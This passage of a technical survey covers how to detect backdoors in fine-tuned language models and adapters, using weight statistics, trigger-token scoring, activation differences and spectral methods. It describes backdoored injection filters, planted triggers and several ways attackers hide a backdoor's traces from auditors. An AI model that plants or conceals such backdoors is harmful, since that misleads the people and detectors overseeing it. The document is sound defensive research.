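A null made from clean fine-tunes avoids this, but the auditor has to choose which ones. Clean fine-tunes differ in task, learning rate, adapter rank and random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). If the clean models are too alike, a harmless suspect trained differently will look abnormal, but if they vary a lot, a weak backdoor can go undetected.

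### Classifiers trained on clean and poisoned adapters

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained classifiers to separate clean adapters from backdoored ones. For one layer, they take the adapter's changes to attention's query, key, value and output matrices and compute five statistics for each:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
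- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ), where r is the adapter's rank
- the spectral entropy, −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is the j-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

An adapter with 16 equal singular values has a concentration of 0.06 and an entropy of 2.77, the highest possible at that rank. If one singular value is ten times each of the other 15, the concentration rises to 0.40 and the entropy falls to 2.30. The researchers expected backdoors to produce the second pattern, because a rule that links one trigger to one response is simple and should need few directions.

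The statistics take little compute. A standard factorisation of the adapter's two stored matrices, B and A, gives an r by r matrix with the same nonzero singular values as ΔW. At rank 16, the auditor can decompose a 16 by 16 matrix instead of one with thousands of rows. Only the kurtosis requires the full ΔW.

Five statistics for each of four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. The classifier is a logistic regression that rescales each number by its mean and standard deviation across the training adapters, then converts a sum with learned weights to a score between 0 and 1. The cutoff comes from the scores of adapters held back from training. If all the poisoned adapters in this group score higher than all the clean ones, the cutoff is a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score.

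For each of three base models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B), Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 400 clean adapters, 50 on each of eight datasets covering tasks such as arithmetic and coding. They also trained 100 poisoned adapters, half with the rare token "cf" as the trigger and half with the phrase "Important update:". Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data. The classifiers made no errors on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for any of the base models.

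No single statistic separated poisoned adapters from clean ones well. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect separation. Averaged over the four attention matrices, the concentration had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83 depending on the base model, and the entropy 0.75 to 0.82. Kurtosis ranged from 0.79 to 0.98. The two measures of size were much weaker, at 0.62 to 0.65 for the largest singular value and 0.57 to 0.61 for the Frobenius norm.

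The strongest direction sometimes revealed what the backdoor does. In Llama, the researchers took the top output direction of the change to the attention output matrix, converted it into a ranked list of tokens, much as the logit lens does, and looked for the planted response, a word such as "HACKED". In clean adapters, no form of the word appeared in the top 20. Its average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training data was poisoned and 9.59 when 3% was. At 1%, the word was nearly always missing from the top 20, so an auditor can't rely on this method to reveal what a weak backdoor does.

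The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. The test adapters were new training runs, but they used the same two triggers, the same poisoning rates and four of the same eight datasets as the adapters the classifier had learned from. An auditor would face triggers and responses the classifier had never seen. The adapters in the main experiments also changed only layer 21, so the whole backdoor had to be there. When the researchers trained adapters at other layers, clean and poisoned ones were much harder to separate. On a combined measure of separability from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79, layer 3 0.27 and layer 9 0.07. An ordinary adapter changes every layer, so a backdoor could be in any of them.

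Each base model also needs its own classifier. When the researchers averaged the statistics over whole adapters and compared 2,104 of them, the adapters grouped mainly by base model, with a smaller shift between clean and poisoned adapters within each group. An auditor would therefore have to train hundreds of labelled adapters for every new base model. The researchers also assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

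### Loss of accuracy in a larger model

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested similar statistics on adapters for a security task. The clean adapters turn a Qwen 2.5 model into a filter that labels each prompt as harmless or as an injection, which is text that tries to override another model's instructions. The backdoored adapters are meant to label an injection harmless when it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Each adapter changes 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers, and Lelle summarised them all with 19 statistics.

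In a model with 1.5 billion weights, one statistic perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones. The statistic is the standard deviation, across the 196 matrices, of the root-mean-square size of ΔW's entries (the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries). A high value means the adapter changed some matrices much more than others. The clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119. If the statistic were unrelated to poisoning, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest values only about once in 46,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

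The same statistic largely failed on the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen, and a different statistic worked best on a small Llama model.

| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUC, unevenness of the change across matrices | AUC, average size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

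No statistic Lelle tried at 7B scored above 0.70. With only four clean adapters, a useless statistic would typically score within about 0.16 of 0.5, so 0.65 is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The perfect score on Llama is also weak evidence, because a useless statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics.

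The random seed explains most of the failure at 7B. In these experiments, it sets the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison. In the same units of 10⁻⁴, adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 0.573 and 0.600, and those trained with seed 42 scored between 0.623 and 0.642, regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on. Every poisoned adapter from seed 1 therefore scored lower than the clean adapter from seed 42. Poisoning raised the average score by about 4.2 times the standard deviation of the clean adapters at 1.5B, but by only about 0.26 times at 7B.

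In random-matrix theory, proportionally smaller changes can be detected against random noise as matrices get larger, so the theory's detection threshold doesn't explain this loss. Here the change has to be detected against the variation between clean fine-tunes, which nearly doubled from the smaller model to the larger one, while the effect of poisoning shrank to about a ninth of its size. The larger model also needed fewer poisoned examples. With 15 added to the 546 clean ones, the trigger worked 96% of the time at 7B but only 31% at 1.5B. A backdoor that takes fewer examples to install may well leave a smaller trace.

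The adapter's rank causes a similar problem, but an auditor can fix it. At rank 8, all the 1.5B adapters scored below the cutoff for rank 16, so the detector flagged none of them. At rank 32, all of them scored above it, including the clean ones. Within each rank, the scores still separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly. Published adapters normally come with a file listing their rank, so the auditor can train clean adapters of the same rank. But the task, learning rate and length of training may not be public, and Lelle's clean adapters were alike in all three. The gap between the highest clean score and the lowest poisoned one is only about 1%, so a clean adapter trained on a different dataset might easily cross it.

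Lelle disagrees with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues about what reveals a backdoor. The size of ΔW was the best clue in Lelle's adapters and the worst in theirs. The choice of clean adapters could explain this, because training on eight different tasks should vary the size enough to hide a shift of 1% to 3%. Lelle also rejects the idea that a backdoor concentrates ΔW in a few directions, since the measures of concentration had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. That conclusion seems too strong, because the average spectral entropy of the MLP matrices in the same adapters had an AUC of 0.92. It was lower in poisoned adapters, which means that their singular values were more concentrated. The result may depend on which matrices are measured, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention.

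Weight analysis worked less well on larger models in the TrojAI programme, as it did in the pair of Qwen models. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran TrojAI from 2020, with competing teams building backdoor detectors for image, language and other models. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis was fast and did best on smaller models when reference models were available. It was much less effective on large, complex architectures, because the backdoor's traces were no longer statistically significant. According to the report, the most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Its advantage grew with model size, although it needs far more computation.

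Reese and colleagues also found that a detector built for one kind of model often failed on another, and that models can develop backdoor-like weaknesses that no one planted. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Such weaknesses make it harder to tell a planted change from ordinary training. If most clean fine-tunes of a base model share one, it will fall within the normal range of a null built from them.

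### Calibrating on clean fine-tunes only

A classifier must be trained on examples of backdoors, and the next attacker may use one that is unlike any of them. Khilar's method needs only clean fine-tunes. It scores every token in the vocabulary by how much the response of the suspect model's early layers to that token has changed, then checks whether the score is unusual for that token.

The comparison subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect model's weights, instead of subtracting the base model's weights. This cancels some of the changes that all fine-tunes share.

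1. Run the base model on every token, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and record the vector that reaches each reader matrix. The average over the five openings is x(k) for token k.
2. For each reader, multiply x(k) by the suspect's matrix minus the reference's, and measure the length of the result. Average these lengths over the readers in one layer's attention part, or in its MLP part, to get the raw score s(k).
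3. Compute the same raw score for every pair of clean fine-tunes. Five of them make ten pairs. For each token, record the mean m(k) and the standard deviation d(k) over the pairs.
4. Convert the raw score to a standard score, z(k) = (s(k) − m(k)) / d(k).
5. Repeat this for the attention and MLP parts of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keep each token's highest standard score among the ten.
6. Discard tokens that contain anything but letters or have fewer than three of them, and return the token with the highest score.

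The first step records tokens' vectors inside the model because a token's vector changes as it passes through the layers. By layer 8 it may look very different from the starting vector. In tests where the trace of the backdoor was only in layer 6 and later, the starting vectors led to the trigger in 8 of 12 models and the recorded ones in all 12, if variants in capitalisation count as correct. Recording takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the auditor can reuse the result for every suspect model made from the same base.

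The fourth step matters because raw scores mostly reflect the base model, which is why the scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. As an invented example, suppose the token "the" has a raw score of 8.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" has 3.0, so "the" ranks first. If clean pairs average 7.9 for "the" with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.0 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 0.2, then the standard score is 0.2 for "the" and 10 for "ledger", and "ledger" ranks first. Khilar compared the two rankings on three backdoored models. A trigger token came first in all three when ranked by standard score, and in none when ranked by raw score.

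Treating these standard scores as normally distributed would be misleading, because the ten clean pairs share the same five models, which makes the standard deviations rough estimates, and because the method picks the highest of nearly half a million scores. Even for clean models, the highest scores ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 depending on the layer and part. To reduce false alarms, the method sets a minimum standard deviation, so that a token doesn't score highly just because the clean pairs happened to agree on it.

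In the model whose trigger is "Quartz ledger:", the tokenizer splits the phrase into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". The method ranked " ledger" first among the vocabulary's 49,152 tokens without being told the phrase, its length or whether a backdoor existed. An auditor could then test phrases containing that word in a controlled setting and see whether the model's answers change.

Khilar finalized the scoring procedure before training the models for the main test. The procedure returned a trigger token in all 14 backdoored models: eight versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium, both with about 360 million weights. The 14 models contain only six different triggers, each used in two or three training runs. The result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 81% if the training runs are treated as independent, or as low as 61% if only the triggers are. The method also succeeded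 on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which Khilar leaves out of the count because clean versions of that model answered at most 57% of the questions correctly.

An auditor can also use the same scores for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all. The auditor sets a cutoff at the highest score from any held-out clean model and flags suspects that score above it. This initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every ΔW to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. As with Lelle's adapter ranks, a difference in training settings had looked like a backdoor until the method corrected for it. The clean models' task seems to matter less, since the method still worked when they were trained on a task unrelated to the suspect's.

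All the models in the main test learned one artificial task, answering questions about 171 capital cities. The trigger always switched on the same behaviour, agreeing with the user's suggestion, and appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, compared with the 1% to 5% that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used. The largest of these models has half a billion weights. At 1.5 billion weights, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th, so nobody knows whether standard scores would work at that size. Khilar is the sole author, and independent replication would make the result more convincing. Even on small models, an attacker who knows the statistic can train against it.

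Keeping the embedding table fixed in all the fine-tunes made the test harder than many real audits. This table gives each token its starting vector, and when an attacker trains it too, the trigger's row may move unusually far. Khilar recounts that researchers working on the language model BERT in 2022 measured how far each token moved, adjusted for how common the token is. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1. An auditor with the base model should therefore compare the two embedding tables first, since this takes almost no work.

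### Traces without a working backdoor

Both the norm statistic and the token scores can reveal a trigger that has little or no effect on the model. On a 1.5B model, Lelle trained an adapter with ten poisoned examples, and its trigger worked no more often than on a clean adapter (1.7% of the time). Yet its norm statistic was 1.113, higher than the average of 1.085 for adapters trained with 20 poisoned examples, whose triggers worked about 73% of the time. The statistic seems to respond to contradictory examples in the training data, whether or not the model learned a usable backdoor from them. Similarly, Khilar's method still ranked a trigger token first in a Qwen model that had lost its backdoor during further training.

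The weights that carry the trace may also contribute little to the behaviour. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Restoring whole layers from the bottom up disabled the backdoor only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. No single block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor to work. The model apparently stores several copies of its response to the trigger, so the scan can find one copy while the others keep working.

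In Lelle's adapters, poisoning increased the size of the weight change most in the MLP's gate matrices (by 2.9%, compared with 1.9% in its down matrices), but the backdoor depended most on the down matrices. Lelle tested this by running a backdoored adapter while replacing the outputs of one kind of matrix, in four neighbouring layers, with those of a clean adapter. At the most effective layers, replacing the down matrices' outputs cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%, and replacing the gate matrices' outputs cut it to 10%. Replacing the outputs of attention's value matrices never cut it below 47%. The experiment covers only one pair of adapters, but it is a reason not to assume that a backdoor is located where the weights changed most.

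Word frequency could also explain the words that Khilar's method returns. The training data for the "Quartz ledger:" model included decoys, phrases followed by normal answers, so that a method couldn't succeed just by detecting a special prefix. The decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". The trigger and each decoy were equally common, so "ledger" appeared in three times as many prompts as "Basalt" or "tally". A method that returned the most repeated prefix word would therefore also have named part of the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls, trained on the same prompts with normal answers, show that this is a real concern for methods that read triggers from ΔW.

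A recovered word can be useful whatever the reason for its high score. Khilar tested six development models, deleting the recovered word from each prompt before running the model. The triggers' average success rate fell from 100% to 5%, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change. The highest success rate after deletion was 23%, for the trigger "Violet ledger:".

### How many alarms would be correct

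Sites such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and presumably only a small share are poisoned. Suppose the share is 1 in 1,000, and a detector catches 97% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 adapters, it would flag 97 of the 100 poisoned ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 97 of its 2,095 alarms, or about 5%, would be correct.

Catching the last three poisoned adapters would hardly change that figure. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low would require testing about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 for each base model. If a detector flags none of 50, its true false positive rate could still be almost 6%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of alarms would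 be correct even if the detector caught every poisoned adapter.

A detector's alarms are more reliable when the auditor has a specific reason for suspicion. If one in ten of the models examined is poisoned, 84% of the same detector's alarms are correct. A second test also helps if it makes different mistakes. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 2,095 flagged adapters and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, about 70% of the adapters flagged twice would be poisoned. Two statistics of ΔW might not be independent enough, because an unusual learning rate could set off both. Running the model is a more independent check, and it takes much less work when a detection method has returned a candidate trigger word to try.

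## Looking for traces in activations

An auditor who can run both models can give them the same ordinary text and subtract the base model's activations from the suspect's. This can reveal a planted change even if the text doesn't contain the trigger, because a change aimed at one kind of input usually slightly affects all the others too. In one test, an AI agent used these differences to work out the broad aim of the training for 30 of 33 narrowly trained models. But narrow training leaves an unusually strong trace, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of it.

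### Why a targeted change affects ordinary text

Suppose someone adds a rank-one change βuvᵀ to a matrix that writes to the residual stream. When the matrix receives a vector m, the change adds

β(v·m)u

to its output. This always points along u, and its size depends on the dot product v·m. The effect is greatest when m points along v, which is what an attacker would want the trigger to produce.

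For an unrelated input, v·m is small but almost never zero. In 4,096 dimensions it is typically 1/64 of its maximum, so the change affects an ordinary token about 1/64 as much as it affects the trigger. That may be too little to alter what the model writes, but an auditor can still measure it. If nothing else has changed, both models compute identical activations up to the altered matrix, and every difference immediately after it is a multiple of u. The auditor could then recover u from a single token, apart from rounding errors.

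Most fine-tunes change many matrices, so the differences vary from text to text, and the auditor has to average them. For the rank-one change, the average is β(v·m̄)u, where m̄ is the average of m over the texts. The constant part of the effect, which comes from m̄, doesn't shrink with averaging. The random part, which is positive on some texts and negative on others, mostly cancels, shrinking to a hundredth of its size over 10,000 texts. If m̄ accounts for half of the squared length of a typical m, and v is unrelated to ordinary activations, the constant part is about 1/90 of the trigger's effect, and averaging reduces the random part to about 1/9,000 of it.

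### Changes that leave no trace on ordinary text

The average squared size of this leakage over n ordinary inputs is β²vᵀCv/n, where C is the sum of mmᵀ over those inputs. It is zero only if none of the inputs has a component along v. AlphaEdit aims for this by restricting its edits to directions along which inputs from the sampled text have no component.

ROME reduces the leakage on ordinary text but doesn't eliminate it. In the two-neuron example used earlier to explain ROME, protecting ordinary text cuts the leakage to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, which makes the edit harder to find in the activations. It also makes the edit's singular value about 40% larger, so the edit is easier to find in the weights.

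A nonlinearity can remove the leakage almost completely. Suppose an attacker uses one neuron to recognise the trigger, and the neuron outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. If the trigger produces an input of 64 and ordinary text produces inputs with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 32 separates the two by a wide margin. Many recent models use smooth functions that never reach exactly zero, but ordinary inputs are so far below the threshold that the output would be smaller than the rounding error.

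An attacker can also remove the trace, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did by training their backdoored models to match the base model on clean prompts.

### Why weights and activations can give different directions

If ΔW acts through several directions, the average difference just after the changed matrix is the sum of βᵢ(vᵢ·m̄)uᵢ. Each direction's contribution depends on both its strength and how much ordinary text activates it. Suppose one direction has strength 10 and its input vector has dot product 0.01 with m̄, while a second has strength 1 and dot product 0.5. The first contributes 0.1 and the second 0.5, so the average difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the strongest direction in the weights.

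Later layers rotate and mix the activation difference that a weight change produces, and changes in other layers add to it, so an auditor shouldn't expect the top singular vector of ΔW to match the average activation difference in the middle of the model. A mismatch doesn't mean either is wrong.

By the same reasoning, a nonzero average difference is weak evidence of planting. Even if ΔW were pure noise, the average difference would be ΔWm̄, which is almost never zero. If m̄ accounts for half of the squared length of a typical m, this constant vector would be about as long as the part that varies from text to text. The auditor therefore has to find out what the difference means.

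### Reading the difference

The activation method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested is the Activation Difference Lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025). For each of the first five token positions, it averages the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations over 10,000 unrelated texts. Minder and colleagues interpreted the five resulting vectors in three ways.

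- The logit lens converts each vector into a ranked list of tokens.
- Patchscope, an existing interpretability tool, gives the fine-tuned model a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The prompt ends with a question mark, and Patchscope replaces the activation there with a scaled copy of the vector. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector represents.
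- Steering adds a scaled copy of the vector at every position while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates what the fine-tune added.

The results of Patchscope and steering depend on the scale. For Patchscope, the researchers used a language model to choose, from 30 scales, the one that gave the most coherent set of tokens. For steering, they searched for the largest scale at which the text still made sense. They also ran Patchscope with three different sets of example words in the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all three, to reduce the influence of those words.

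The 33 test models came from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

| Kind of fine-tune | Number of models | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents that treat a false claim as true, such as wrong advice on baking cakes |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice |
| Taboo | 6 | A guessing game in which the model hides a word and gives hints |
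| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number sequences that made the model prefer cats |

For the model trained on number sequences, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the same model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned words including "stocks", "options" and "investments".

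Across kinds of fine-tune, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training. These figures are somewhat generous because the language model that judged relevance knew what the training was about, and the researchers reported the best of the five positions for each model.

In a harder test, Minder and colleagues checked whether an agent that didn't know what the model had been trained on could work it out. They gave the agent, which was built on GPT-5, the token lists and steered answers, and let it send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model graded the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details. For comparison, other agents got ordinary answers from the models but no activation results.

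| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The activation results helped the agent far more than 45 extra prompts did. Minder and colleagues describe the agent as over 30 times better at finding specific details, but that ratio is imprecise because the comparison agents almost never succeeded. The advantage also depended on the kind of fine-tune. Agents without activation results did very well on the Taboo models, whose responses openly explain the game they learned. Access to the activation results still raised the grades when the researchers repeated the evaluation with a different agent and several different graders.

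The method also worked with a more distant reference model. Most of the fine-tunes started from chat models. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers repeated the test using the version from before chat training as the reference. The difference then included everything the model had learned from chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. An auditor who can't get a suspect model's immediate parent may therefore be able to use an earlier ancestor.

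### The trace as a constant bias

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When a model is trained only on documents about a false baking fact, it can predict them better by representing baking all the time. Nothing in the training data penalizes this on other subjects. The bias then appears on unrelated text, even at the first few tokens, before there is enough text to identify the subject.

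To test this, they removed the bias while the model ran. If h_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation, h_base is the base model's activation on the same text, and d is the average difference rescaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h_ft − d(d·(h_ft − h_base)).

This edit restores the base model's value along d and leaves everything else unchanged. In all three models tested, the edit made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data, so the bias had been helping there. On ordinary text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma they became slightly worse, and restoring unrelated directions had about the same effect. Fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations more widely, which made any such edit disruptive.

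If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the bias. Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text with 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding just 4,000 samples reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With twice as much ordinary text as false-fact documents, steering had barely more effect than on a normal model, though some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model.

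Mixing in ordinary text made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was greatest in the Llama model, where even the smallest amount removed the trace. The effect was much smaller in the other two models, so an attacker could hide most of the trace and still plant the fact. Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace and made the models learn the false facts less well.

### What narrow test models can stand for

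Researchers often use narrow fine-tunes as test models because they know exactly what the training was meant to do. Minder and colleagues warn that this can make a detection method look better than it is. They found little or no readable trace in models with broad chat training. Models adapted to a specialised field, with more varied data than narrow fine-tunes, gave weaker traces that were still partly detectable. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into a test model's training as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

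The warning may apply to weight-based methods too, because more similar training examples should make the top singular vectors of ΔW easier to interpret. A method that succeeds on one of these models may do worse on a backdoor that makes up 1% of a varied training set. The mixing experiments didn't include such a backdoor, but its share of the training data would be far smaller than the half at which the agent failed.

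The 33 test models had habits or false beliefs that were always present, which suits a method that averages over ordinary text. None had a backdoor with a trigger. A harmless narrow fine-tune should leave the same kind of trace too. For the model with false beliefs about baking, the token list included "Culinary" and "masterful", which would fit a model trained on correct recipes just as well. An auditor can use the list to decide what to ask the suspect model about, but has to check the answers for errors separately.

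The method is still worth trying first on an undocumented suspect model, because it needs no training and only a small amount of text. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is unmodified, since training on varied data also gives that result.

Other ways of interpreting the difference have not clearly improved on these results. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a trained model to describe activations in words. Applied to the difference between each Taboo model and its original, this method named the secret word in most cases. The method did not match the Activation Difference Lens on emergent misalignment, possibly because its descriptions emphasised the format of the training data over the subject. The study also found differences at tokens that refer to the model itself, such as the tag marking the assistant's turn, so these tokens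 may also be worth examining.

Another approach uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe activations as combinations of a few recurring features. Crosscoders, a variant, join the two models' activations into one long vector and learn features for both together. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) proposes that learning features directly from the difference between the activations should work better for detecting backdoors. There is good reason to expect this, because an autoencoder could leave out a small change and still reproduce the joined vector almost perfectly. If each model's activation has length 100 and the change has length 1, the change accounts for about 1/20,000 of the joined vector's squared length.

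### Spectral signatures of poisoned examples

Researchers used singular values of activations to detect backdoors well before they compared language models this way. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) considers an image classifier trained on data that an attacker may have poisoned. The attacker takes images from one class, stamps them with a small mark, labels them as another class and adds them to the training data. The classifier learns to treat the mark as evidence for the false label, so the poisoned images should have distinctive activations in its later layers.

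The method examines the images with one label at a time.

1. Run each image through the trained classifier and record its activation vector R(xᵢ) at a late layer.
2. Subtract the average vector R̄, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of this matrix, which is the direction in which the images vary most.
4. Give each image the outlier score ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)².
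5. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain the classifier. The number removed is one and a half times the largest number that the attacker could plausibly have added.

Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the scores should work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the images, and let Δ be the difference between the average activations of clean and poisoned images. They call the two groups ε-spectrally separable if some cutoff on the distance from the overall average along v puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, a sufficient condition is

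‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The condition works because mixing the two groups adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ. When 5% of the images are poisoned, the condition requires the groups' averages to be about 11σ apart. Mixing then adds 5.7σ² of variance along Δ, compared with at most σ² from variation within the groups, so the top singular vector has to point largely along Δ.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class and 250 or 500 poisoned ones added. In the main results, the mark caused the intended error in 74% to nearly 100% of test images before cleaning. After removal and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. In most cases the method removed every poisoned image. At worst it left 57 of 250, in the case where the backdoor had worked least well. The method didn't work on raw pixels, where the mark is too small a part of the image.

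This method is designed to detect unusual examples in a set that contains poisoned ones, so the auditor of a downloaded model can't use it. If the auditor has only clean inputs, ε is zero and the extra variance disappears, however strong the backdoor is. A company that logs its model's inputs may have some triggered ones, but probably very few. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, the sufficient condition would require the averages to be 245σ apart.

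### Why random-matrix thresholds fit activations poorly

An outlier in a set of activations doesn't usually mean anything is wrong. Random-matrix thresholds assume noise whose entries are independent, but a network's activations share structure across inputs. For 10,000 tokens with 4,096 activations each and a typical entry of size s, independent noise would have a largest singular value of about 164s. A direction that accounted for only 1% of the total squared length, such as one that distinguishes code from prose, would have a singular value of about 640s.

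A few tokens can cause the same problem. Minder and colleagues excluded the first three positions when calculating the normal length of an activation, because activations there are often unusually long. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the standard software for fitting one of their decoding lenses skips the first 16 positions of each text for a similar reason. Both groups attribute this to attention sinks, which are early tokens that many later tokens attend to. In the example above, one token with an activation 100 times the normal length would by itself produce a singular value near 6,400s. A few coordinates that are always large would have a similar effect.

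The image classifiers of Tran and colleagues show how little the spectrum of a poisoned set reveals without a clean one for comparison.

| Images | Largest value | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, clean | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds, with poisoned images | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats, clean | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats, with poisoned images | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

Poisoning clearly raised the largest value in both classes. But the largest value was 17% higher for clean birds than for clean cats, so a cutoff derived from pure noise would not show how large a value is normal. The condition for separability has the same weakness. σ² must be at least as large as the variance along the strongest ordinary direction, so a direction with 100 times the usual variance would make the required distance ten times as large.

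Activations can also vary more with ordinary differences between examples than with the trigger. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, studied models that suggest a name for a piece of code. The trigger was inserted code that never runs. The top direction of variation alone did not identify the poisoned examples, so they scored each example along several top directions and found almost all the poisoned ones.

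Detection also depended on the choice of activations. In a model that reads code as a sequence of tokens, the encoder's output separated poisoned examples from clean ones, but the token embeddings didn't. In a model that reads the code's syntax tree, the encoder's output didn't separate them, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used the vectors that the model's attention mechanism passes to the decoder. An auditor who checked only one layer and one direction could easily miss a backdoor that was visible in other layers or directions.

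Comparing two models' activations on the same text removes much of the ordinary structure, but not all of it. Even if the weight difference ΔW were pure noise, each activation difference would be ΔWm, so any direction in which the input m varies strongly would produce a strong direction in the differences. ΔW itself doesn't depend on which text the auditor chooses, so random-matrix thresholds suit its diffuse part better than they suit activation differences.

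### Comparing successive versions of a model

A null distribution from clean updates makes it possible to test an update without a theory of what activations should look like. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) uses one in MIST, which checks whether an update to an image classifier introduced a backdoor. The "spectrum" here is a histogram of activations and is unrelated to singular values.

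MIST runs clean test images through the old and new versions of the classifier. For each version, it takes the values in the last convolutional layer before the nonlinearity, groups them by predicted class, scales them to between −1 and 1, and makes a histogram for each class. It then computes the distance between the old and new histograms for each class. To learn what distances are normal, Pasini and colleagues repeatedly split the original clean training data in half, trained a network on one half and fine-tuned it on the other. They calculated the average distances μ and their covariance Σ from fifteen such pairs of networks, before and after fine-tuning.

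If x is the list of distances for the suspect update, the test statistic is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

D² measures how far x is from the average, adjusted for how much each distance varies and how strongly the distances tend to rise together. MIST raises an alarm if D² exceeds the 99.9th percentile of a chi-squared distribution.

| Dataset | Classes | Backdoored updates detected | False alarms | False alarms after one more clean update |
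| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA (faces) | 8 | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

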